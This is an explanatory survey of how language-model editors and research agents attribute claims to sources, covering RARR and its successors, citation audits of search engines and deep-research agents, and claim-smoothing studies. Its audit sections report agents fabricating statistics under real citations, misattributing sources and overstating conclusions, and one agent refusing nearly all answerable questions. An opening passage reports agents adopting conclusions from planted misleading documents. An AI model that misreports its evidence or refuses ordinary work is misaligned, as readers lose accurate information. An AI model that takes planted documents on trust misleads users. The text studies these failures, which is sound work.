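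A valid attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Chiang and Lee come closest to measuring that frequency, since their models mixed up namesakes without being prompted to, but they chose only names that several people share. For false evidence, the overall rate is the chance that a misleading document exists for a question, times the chance that the agent finds it, times the chance that the agent then adopts its conclusion. Zhu and colleagues measured the last two. One of their agents found a planted document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76% of those, or 55% of all tasks. If one real question in a hundred had such a document, the same agent would be misled on about one question in 180. Nobody knows the true share of questions that have one, and it would rise if people began to publish misleading documents for agents to find.

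## Experiments in revising text to fit the evidence

A checker's verdicts can be used to correct a text as well as to score it. The agent that Zhu and colleagues used against planted documents, for example, rewrote the reports it checked. Mistakes matter more in correction, because an editor that acts on one wrong verdict can put a new error into the text, while the same verdict would barely change a score averaged over many claims.

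### When a sentence counts as attributed

Most revision experiments use a standard from Rashkin and colleagues called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s meets the standard if a reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source. Annotators first decide whether they can understand the statement in its context, and only then whether the source supports it.

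The definition applies to a statement made at a particular time. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is attributable to a page that dates his death to 29 November 2001 if the sentence was written in 2021, but not if it was written in 2010. The reader affirms the statement "with a chosen level of confidence", so whoever runs the test decides how strict it is.

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) applied the test to each sentence rather than each atomic claim, because linguists do not agree on what counts as one claim. Its instructions to annotators were strict. For example, one sentence stated that the South Carolina Gamecocks won the 2017 women's college basketball tournament. The evidence described their 67–55 win over Mississippi State for their first national championship but did not give the year, so annotators had to mark the sentence as not attributed even though it was true.

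### How RARR revises a passage

RARR ("Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision") works on finished text from any model, in six steps. Gao and colleagues illustrate the steps with a passage about breathing, which they wrote themselves as a worked example for PaLM, the Google language model that runs the system. According to the passage, the nose switches between nostrils, about every 45 minutes during sleep, to prevent a buildup of mucus.

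1. **Questions.** PaLM writes questions covering everything in the passage that needs checking, such as how often the nostrils switch. It does this three times, and the program pools the results.
2. **Search.** The program enters each question into Google and takes five web pages.
3. **Snippets.** It cuts the pages into overlapping extracts of four sentences. A second model ranks them by relevance, and the program keeps the best one for each question.
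4. **Agreement check.** PaLM works out how the passage would answer the question and how the snippet would, then compares the two answers. Here the passage gives 45 minutes and the snippet about 2 hours.
5. **Edit.** If the answers disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible, so "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours". The program rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the passage.
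6. **Attribution report.** The program selects up to five snippets to show the reader. For every possible set, it adds up the relevance of the best snippet for each question, and it picks the set with the highest total.

RARR therefore splits a passage into questions, whereas FActScore and its successors split it into statements. A question such as "How often do your nostrils switch?" leaves out the answer, so the search does not favor pages that repeat "45 minutes". Steps 4 and 5 handle one snippet at a time, each time starting from the passage as edited so far. If two snippets disagree on the same point, the edit based on the later one stands.

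Even the hand-written correction is not fully attributable to the snippet, which gives 2 hours as an average and doesn't mention sleep. The corrected sentence still begins "When you sleep".

### Measuring attribution and preservation

Let *x* be the original passage, *y* the revised one and *A* the attribution report. Attribution is the share of sentences in *y* that the report fully supports:

Attr(*y*, *A*) = average over sentences *s* in *y* of AIS(*s*, *A*),

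where AIS is 1 or 0. The automatic version, auto-AIS, replaces the annotator with an entailment model. It rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone, estimates the probability that each snippet entails it, and keeps the highest:

Attr<sub>auto</sub>(*y*, *A*) = average over *s* of max<sub>*e* ∈ *A*</sub> NLI(*e*, *s*).

The automatic scores correlated with human judgments (0.74) but were usually too high. On unedited answers to factual questions, the auto-AIS score was 45.6%, while the annotators' score was 35.4%. Because auto-AIS takes only the best single snippet for each sentence, it also tends to score a sentence poorly when its two facts come from different pages.

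Preservation has two parts. Annotators judge whether the revision fully keeps the original intent (1 or 0). A program then counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn *x* into *y*, known as the Levenshtein distance:

Pres<sub>Lev</sub>(*x*, *y*) = max(1 − Lev(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), 0).

The nasal passage has 170 characters and the correction changes 7 of them, so the two versions are 96% similar. Combined preservation is this similarity multiplied by the score for preserving intent, so it drops to zero if the intent changes.

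An editor can do nothing useful and still score 100% on attribution, by replacing the passage with a copy of a retrieved page, or 100% on preservation, by leaving the passage alone. Gao and colleagues therefore combine the two measures in a harmonic mean, F1<sub>AP</sub>. Neither part of preservation depends on whether the facts are right. Annotators are told to ignore factual differences when judging intent, and the instructions include an example in which two passages are rated very similar although one gives the British health service's budget as £176.5 billion and the other as £118 billion.

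### Results on three tasks

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two other editors, EFEC and LaMDA. EFEC, a smaller model trained on FEVER's single-sentence claims, received the evidence that RARR had found. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, drafts a reply, runs its own searches, and writes a new reply. They tested the editors on 150 passages from each of three tasks: answers to factual questions, chains of reasoning toward a yes-or-no answer, and replies in a conversation. The table gives the scores in percent. People assigned all of them except similarity, which a program measured.

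| Task | Editor | Attribution before → after | Intent kept | Similarity | F1<sub>AP</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 39.1 | 17.1 |
| Factual answers | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 57.0 |
| Reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 31.0 | 7.1 |
| Reasoning | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 30.0 |
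| Reasoning | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 89.9 | 45.9 |
| Conversation | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 39.4 | 31.9 |
| Conversation | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3 | 24.8 | 16.6 |
| Conversation | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 41.5 |

EFEC has the highest attribution on every task, mostly because it deletes text. One passage named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission, gave 2014 as the year the commission was created, and wrongly gave 2016 as the year of its report. EFEC reduced this to one sentence about the commission's creation, which is fully attributed but omits the rest. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and kept everything else. Gao and colleagues caution that EFEC and LaMDA were not designed to preserve a passage of several sentences, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they perform their own tasks.

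RARR's gains are modest. After its edits, between 57% and 72% of sentences still lacked full support. To see how much better an editor could do, the researchers revised 30 factual answers by hand until every sentence was attributable. They kept 88% of the text, which gives an F1<sub>AP</sub> of 93.6, compared with RARR's 57.0.

An average gain also does not show how many sentences got worse. A rise of 8 points could mean that the editor repaired 8 sentences in every 100 and damaged none, or that it repaired 20 and damaged 12. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends counting corrections and regressions separately. Gao and colleagues give only partial data on this, reporting that RARR left 90% of the factual answers unchanged when they were already almost fully attributed.

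### The agreement check and the choice of query

To find out which steps mattered, Gao and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time. These scores are automatic, in percent.

| Version | Factual answers: attribution | Factual answers: similarity | Conversation: attribution | Conversation: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RARR | 45.6 → 54.9 | 89.6 | 18.8 → 29.4 | 80.2 |
| No agreement check | 45.6 → 50.6 | 82.6 | 18.8 → 28.8 | 72.0 |
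| Each sentence as the query | 49.1 → 52.1 | 97.0 | 19.0 → 19.6 | 97.0 |
| Whole passage as the query | 45.4 → 47.2 | 98.4 | 19.7 → 20.6 | 96.3 |

Without the agreement check, the editor has to revise the passage for every snippet, even when they do not conflict. In a passage about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef, the editor replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water" because a snippet described ships' ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general. Removing the check did raise attribution slightly on the reasoning task, from 45.1% to 46.9%, but it also led to more rewriting.

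On factual answers, searching with whole sentences gave almost the same F1<sub>AP</sub> as searching with questions (67.8 against 68.1), but it did so because the text had more support before editing and the editor then changed very little. Gao and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, since a search for a sentence tends to find pages that agree with it. Searching with sentences also works best when the sentence resembles existing web text. When they excluded Wikipedia from the results, the score fell by 7.5 points with sentences and 3.8 with questions. VeriScore, which uses the claim itself as its query, may share this weakness.

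### What RARR gets wrong

RARR sometimes edits a passage to match a snippet that is accurate but irrelevant. One passage correctly stated that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search returned a page advertising the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. RARR changed the broadcaster to MeTV but kept the dates.

More often RARR does nothing, because it edits a claim only when it finds that the evidence disagrees. Claims that the evidence doesn't address stay in the text. Some of these need no source, but others are made up. In Song and colleagues' sample, the evidence contradicted very few of the unsupported claims, so an editor that corrects only contradictions would leave nearly all of them in place.

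RARR also helped little with text that is hard to research. PaLM's answers to questions from the forum ELI5 often contained opinions, and their automatic attribution score rose only from 18.5% to 18.9%. For summaries of news stories, the score fell from 18.3% to 16.9%, partly because the search returned pages about other people with the same name.

In the most instructive failure, a model was asked whether the cartoon character Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five. It answered that he has five fingers, so one hand is enough. RARR correctly changed the number of fingers to four, but the revised passage said that he "therefore" needs only one hand to count to five. Although the conclusion now contradicts the premise, the passage scores higher on attribution than the original and almost perfectly on preservation.

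### Carrying a correction through the text

Kruthof (2026), in *EditPropBench*, tested how well language models avoid this kind of mistake in long texts. Each of the 122 test items is a synthetic research paper with one fact to change. In one example, the size of a dataset drops from 215 documents to 80. Besides the sentences that give the number, the editor has to find those that depend on it:

- a standard label, such as "medium-scale";
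- a close paraphrase of the label, such as "of intermediate scope";
- a free description, such as "neither tiny nor sprawling" or "a few hundred items".

A program generated the papers from a graph of facts, so Kruthof knew which sentences depended on each fact. The main measure, Edit-Ripple Adherence, is the share of dependent sentences that the editor updates correctly. Other measures record whether the editor made the requested change and whether it damaged unrelated sentences.

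Models handled numbers and standard labels almost perfectly. On the paraphrases and free descriptions, five models scored between 14.8% and 70.5%, and a version of Claude Opus scored highest. In a second test that included the easy sentences, plain find-and-replace scored 75.0% and the best model 90.4%, so an overall score can hide how hard the other sentences are.

Asking Opus to write a plan before editing lowered its score on the hard sentences from 70.5% to 55.5%. With a plan, it failed on 39% of the free descriptions that it had updated correctly without one. Kruthof suggests that the plan may have left out sentences or made the model too cautious, but did not test these explanations.

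Another language model judged most of the hard cases, and it agreed closely with an independent human rater, though on a small sample. The use of synthetic papers is a limited weakness because real papers contain similar dependencies. A classifier found descriptions that rest on a number in 74 of 199 recent papers on language processing. But EditPropBench mostly tests descriptions, while the detail about Homer's fingers is a step in an argument. The editors in EditPropBench were also given the fact to change and a reliable new value. A system like RARR has to find both, so RARR's overall success rate should be lower.

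### Faster editors and better searches

RARR needed a very large model, especially for editing. With a version of PaLM about a ninth the size, attribution on factual answers was 49.9% instead of 54.9%. In *PURR*, Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to do the editing. GPT-3.5 summarized web pages on about 6,000 questions and then inserted errors, such as wrong dates or swapped names, into its summaries. The small model learned to restore the clean summary from the damaged one and the evidence. The training examples cost about $250 to make.

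PURR edits a passage in about 2 seconds, compared with 40 for RARR. Its F1<sub>AP</sub> was also 3 to 6 points higher on the same three tasks, based on the automatic measures. It reads all the evidence at once, so it can combine several pages in one edit.

Most of PURR's remaining failures began before the editing step. Among 20 cases with low attribution after revision, the questions had missed part of the passage in 7, the search had missed the best evidence in 9, and the editor was at fault in only 1. In that case, the passage credited James Marion Sims with the first cesarean section, in 1846. A retrieved snippet dated the first documented one to 1610, and PURR changed the passage to say that Sims had performed it in 1610. The automatic attribution score rose from 0 to 0.20 despite this error.

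In *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the search. They note that RARR can generate questions that don't address what a passage says, such as how tall Mount Rainier is when the passage describes how dangerous it is. Their system, FIDES, searches with atomic claims instead and pools the evidence for all the claims in a sentence. The table shows the attribution of GPT-3.5's answers on three sets of questions, before and after editing.

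| Questions | RARR | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 61.9 → 64.5 | 80.1 → 79.9 |
| Mintaka | 53.9 → 62.4 | 67.1 → 68.4 |
| Natural Questions | 50.8 → 55.6 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

FIDES is well ahead, but nearly all of its lead exists before it edits anything. Its searches may cover the text better, and pooling helps with sentences that need two sources. The pattern also resembles RARR's results when it used sentences as queries, where initial support was higher and the editor changed less. Some of the lead could therefore come from pages that repeat the model's mistakes, which an attribution score cannot detect.

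Two systems change the editing step. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) blanks out the doubtful words in a claim and has a model fill the gaps from retrieved evidence, so the rest of the sentence cannot change. In *PAVE*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the evidence, rather than the answer, into atomic facts, score how well those facts support a draft, and revise only drafts with low support. This raised accuracy by up to 32.7 points over simpler methods that used the same search and model, though they describe the result as a proof of concept.

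### Removing unsupported claims, and losing true ones

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) addresses RARR's tendency to keep claims it cannot support. The program splits an answer into atomic claims and builds a graph of which passages support or contradict each claim and each other. It uses the graph to calculate the probability that each claim is true. It marks claims above 0.5 as true, those below as false and those at exactly 0.5 as unverified. A language model then corrects the false claims and removes the unverified ones. The program repeats this process until precision reaches a set level or stops rising.

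On answers to ELI5 questions, precision rose by 21 points on average, for example from 78% to 97% with a Llama model. This is less impressive than it looks, partly because the same assessor, running on the same model, guided the corrections and scored the results. An edit that exploited one of its errors would count as an improvement. Another reason is that revising the answers from memory, without evidence, raised precision by 17 points. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included similar forum posts. On biographies, revising from memory sometimes lowered precision.

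In a human study of 30 answers, the program corrected 67.4% of the false claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. The answers contained 2.3 false and 4.4 correct claims on average, so each revision fixed about 1.6 false claims and lost about 1.2 correct ones. In another test, the researchers gave the program 100 true claims for which they had both supporting and conflicting passages. Depending on the model, it kept the meaning of 60% to 87% of them.

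Preserving existing content is even harder in long reports. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five research agents to revise their own reports after simulated user feedback. The agents made the requested change roughly 90% of the time. But when the feedback asked for a missing point, they also damaged or dropped an average of 31% of the points the report had already covered. When it asked for formatting changes, which should not affect the content, they damaged 21%. When told only to reflect on the report and revise it, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time. Most of these agents ran on models that are now old, and larger models may do better.

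Turning the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan reduced the damage by OpenAI's agent from 29.6% to 16.1%, and having a separate model make the edits reduced it to 10.7%. Planning helped here but hurt in EditPropBench. This may be because a plan limits the editor to the listed changes, which protects unrelated content but misses dependent sentences that nobody listed.

### When the evidence is wrong

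RARR resolves every disagreement it detects in favor of the source. Suppose either the text or the source is right in each disagreement, and the source is right in a share *q* of them. Resolving *d* disagreements this way changes the number of true claims by *d*(2*q* − 1). With 100 disagreements and *q* = 0.8, RARR corrects 80 errors and introduces 20. With *q* = 0.4, it corrects 40 and introduces 60, yet attribution rises in both cases.

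As models make fewer mistakes, more of the remaining disagreements will come from bad or misread sources, and *q* will fall. A result from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues fits this expectation. When answers about history already had a precision of around 89% or higher, most rival correctors lowered it with most models, and FactCorrector gained almost nothing.

Gao and colleagues ran one test that comes closer to measuring truth, because the questions behind the passages had known answers. They had PaLM extract a short answer from each revised passage. On factual questions, RARR improved accuracy by about 5%. On the reasoning task, all three editors lowered accuracy, by up to 2.6%. The researchers attribute the drop to misleading evidence and to conclusions left unrevised, as in the Homer Simpson case. Better attribution therefore did not always bring more correct answers.

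The AIS test also counts a sentence as attributed when sources conflict, provided one of them supports it. A stricter rule could require that no source contradicts the sentence, but an editor would then need a way to choose between sources, possibly by date. In *CAAFC* (2026), three language models compared the evidence recorded in AVeriTeC with fresh Google results in cases where the two differed in time, and the majority always preferred the Google results. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) instead recommends combining different kinds of verification, because systems that rely on one retrieval channel inherit its gaps. Changing the search engine may not be enough, since RARR's scores changed by less than 1% when Gao and colleagues replaced Google with Bing.

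Newer evidence can be less accurate, as an example from Gao and colleagues shows. A passage stated that California produces the most peaches in the United States. Searching with that sentence found an article that supported it. Searching with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article in which South Carolina had overtaken California, and RARR changed the text to match. Gao and colleagues present the question as the more impartial query. But US agricultural statistics have long put California far ahead of South Carolina, so RARR replaced a true claim with a false one that the newer article supported.

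## Audits of search engines and research agents in use

RARR looks for sources after a model has written its text. Products such as Perplexity first search the web, then write an answer from what they find and cite the pages, so a reader can in principle check every sentence. Auditors test how often the cited pages support the sentences that cite them.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that later audits build on:

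- **Citation recall** is the share of an answer's sentences that their own citations fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

Despite its name, citation recall is closer to factual precision than to factual recall, because it doesn't measure what the answer leaves out. It covers every sentence about the outside world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic", and exempts only sentences such as questions to the user. Annotators judged support with the AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources) test.

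A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts toward precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. The second cites a page that doesn't support it, and the third cites nothing. Citation recall is one in three sentences, and citation precision is two in three citations.

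Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to four search engines in February and March 2023. The table gives recall and precision as percentages, and the annotators' average rating out of 5 for how useful the answers seemed.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
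| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

On average, citations fully supported about half of the sentences. YouChat, which often cited nothing, lowered this average, and the other three engines averaged 65%. Recall was also higher for Google queries with a short answer (63.4%) than for essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford (44.3%).

The engine with the most precise citations was rated least useful, and the one with the least precise citations was rated most useful. The correlation between precision and usefulness is −0.96, but across only four engines. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some engines copy text from the pages they cite. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but it didn't answer the question.

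### Checking statements against all the listed sources

Readers often can't tell which sentence a citation belongs to, especially when links are listed at the end. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing every statement with every source in the answer. Its program, SourceCheckup, used GPT-4 to write 1,200 questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference work UpToDate and a Reddit forum. Five models answered with sources, and GPT-4 split the answers into statements and judged them. A statement passed if any listed source supported it, which is a more lenient test than citation recall.

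For the models without web access, only 40% to 70% of the links worked. Hardly any of the dead links had an archived page in the Internet Archive, so the models had probably invented them. GPT-4 with web search didn't have this problem, but its sources didn't support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88%, which was higher than the average agreement between two doctors.

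Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, applied the same idea to research agents. For each answer, they made two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. Thoroughness is the share of supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites. The unsupported share is the proportion of statements relevant to the question that no listed source supports.

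They ran 303 questions through nine public systems in August 2025. The results for the research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search are percentages.

| System | Statements relevant to the question | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 87.5 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| Gemini deep research | 12.4 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 |
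| GPT-5 web search | 41.1 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 |
| You.com deep research | 45.5 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 13.2 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Perplexity deep research | 22.5 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |

These figures may be unreliable. In both GPT-5 rows, the first two columns add up to exactly 100, although they measure different things, which suggests a mistake in the calculation or the table. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. The judge model classed nearly 90% of Gemini's and Copilot's statements as irrelevant, so their shares of unsupported statements are based on about three and five statements per answer, respectively. In a sample of 100, the judge model's verdicts on support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts.

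The audit also measured whether answers covered both sides of a dispute, which checking the support for single claims doesn't show. More than half of the questions were leading questions on disputed subjects, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. Depending on the research agent, 55% to 95% of the answers to these questions did not give points on both sides.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

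A citation can fail because the link is dead, because the page is about something else, or because a relevant page doesn't contain the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested for each kind of failure separately. In this study, published in May 2026, 14 models searched the web and wrote reports on questions from two public collections. A program without a language model extracted each cited sentence and its link, and every pair then went through three tests:

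1. **Link works.** The program tries to open the page.
2. **Relevant page.** A language model reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it is on the same topic as the sentence.
3. **Page supports the claim.** A language model compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The citation fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't contain them, or if the judge is unsure.

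The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each test. The first column of figures instead gives the percentage of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Cited report produced | Link works | Relevant page | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
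| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
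| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

A reader who checks only whether a cited page is relevant will miss many unsupported claims. More than nine in ten of GPT-5.4's citations led to a relevant page, but fewer than half led to a page that supported the sentence. Some newer models also scored lower on support than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

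Some of these failures may come from the method. When several uncited sentences precede a cited one, the program applies the citation to all of them. This matches a common citation practice, but it counts an error against the model when an earlier sentence was only an introduction or the model's own inference. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report an agreement rate.

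The number of questions is also unclear. The study describes 130, but every rate in the first column is a multiple of one thirtieth, which is impossible with 130 questions. If each model answered 30, the figures for Pixtral Large come from five reports.

### Raising the number of tool calls

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (actions such as searches) that an agent could make before finishing. The table shows the share of citations whose page supported the claim.

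| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues describe the average decline as about 42%, but the figure is in percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus). More than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages at every setting, so the agents kept finding suitable pages but represented them less accurately. The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to information overload.

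The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. An agent that searches more may write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The number of supported claims could then rise while their share falls. The samples also seem small. Opus's three results at 50 calls are consistent with a total of 49 citations. If so, the support figure has a standard error of about 7 points, and Opus's decline after 30 calls could be chance. GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% is too large to be chance.

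### Where in an agent the errors begin

A research agent is often several programs that pass text to one another. In a typical design, a searcher extracts or summarizes web pages, a researcher turns this material into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each program's output with the text it had received. They distinguish four mistakes in a sentence:

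- The input doesn't support it.
- It relies on input that had no citation.
- The input had citations, but the sentence has none.
- Its citations cover only part of the material it relies on.

One method traces an error in a finished report by starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator made no mistake, the method moves to the program that supplied the supporting passage, and continues until it finds a mistake or reaches a web page. It was applied to 20 research tasks and three open-source systems. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

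In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Yet 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were traced to the orchestrator, partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The tracing rule probably contributes too, because it stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops a citation from the same sentence, the rule counts only the orchestrator's mistake.

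About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were claims that the input did not support, and most of the rest were faulty citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a real source for it.

The most reliable programs handled one document at a time. The mistake rate was 3.8% for AI-Q's extracts from single pages and 62.0% for its summaries of all the pages found by a search. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts in place of the researcher's notes. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so a gain of 5 points is promising but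 not certain. The automatic labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of the 50 sentences checked.

Commercial agents don't reveal their internal messages, but most show users some of their plans and intermediate findings. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used these displays to reconstruct the steps of five commercial agents and one open-source agent. They checked claims in the intermediate findings and the final reports. They counted a claim as fabricated if no retrieved page supported it, and as misattributed if the cited page didn't support it but another retrieved page did.

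OpenAI's agent fabricated 14.6% of its claims and misattributed 7.5%, while Perplexity's fabricated 9.8% and misattributed 12.2%. The combined rate was 22% for both agents and for Gemini's. A check of citations alone would not distinguish the two errors. A better link can fix a misattributed claim but not a fabricated one, because no source supports it.

Early errors sometimes affected later steps. In the agents from OpenAI and Google, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the research. But such chains were uncommon, and less than 2% of planned actions relied on an earlier false claim. The agents also used less of what they found as the research went on, even when later searches returned more relevant pages.

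A further test used 25 questions altered so that no answer existed. Gemini's agent never recognized that a question was unanswerable. Salesforce's open-source agent did so for 80% of them, but also answered none of the 25 similar questions that did have an answer, so it was mostly just refusing to answer.

These rates are higher than ordinary users would see because Zhan and colleagues kept the questions on which two other agents had made the most errors. Their claim checker reached 95.2% accuracy on FEVER and 87.3% on a version of SciFact, whose claims are simpler than those in a research report.

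### Conclusions stronger than their evidence

Each source cited for a claim may support it even though the sources as a whole don't justify it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing", which happens when an agent states a conclusion more firmly or broadly than its mixed or limited evidence allows. For example, one report claimed that a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training a model on dissimilar data from separate institutions. In the cited papers, the method reduced the problem, but results still got worse as the data became more dissimilar.

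Their measure, SmoothScore, differs from an ordinary claim check mainly in its search for contrary evidence:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, with any qualifications.
2. One agent searches all the documents cited in the report for evidence that supports a conclusion. Another searches the same documents for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on cost, for instance, stand next to other findings on cost.
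4. A judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially misleading, and 4 or more that the smoothing is severe.

The study, from October 2026, tested seven systems on four sets of questions. These are the results for the largest set, ResearcherBench.

| System | Average score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
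| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

How much evidence justifies a firm conclusion is partly a matter of opinion. Two people who scored 73 conclusions gave the same score for 58% and were within one point of each other for 96%. The judge agreed with one of them about as often. But that person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more, so the percentages in the third column may be too high. The order of the systems is more reliable, at least where the gaps between them are large.

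One cause seems to be that agents rarely read the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 2%. For the rest, they relied on the extracts in search results, which may leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by giving both models the full text of the documents they had cited and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

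### Laboratories' own figures

Developers can test their models on the kinds of questions their users ask. For the GPT-5 system card of 2025, OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access served as the grader, extracting the claims in each answer and looking for major and minor errors. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people judge the extracted claims independently, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

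Like the review of SAFE's disagreements, this review could not detect mistakes that both sides made. The two sides also disagreed on a quarter of the claims, a large share compared with the error rates measured with the grader, such as 4.5% for GPT-5-thinking. Unless the validation sample contained unusually many doubtful claims, the differences between models are better supported than the error rates themselves.

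OpenAI's later figures require a more accurate grader because the error rates are lower. OpenAI reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were false. If that is the true rate, a grader that catches every false claim but also rejects 1% of the true ones will report about 1.8%. The same problem could affect the reduction OpenAI announced in May 2026 if the underlying rates are similarly low.

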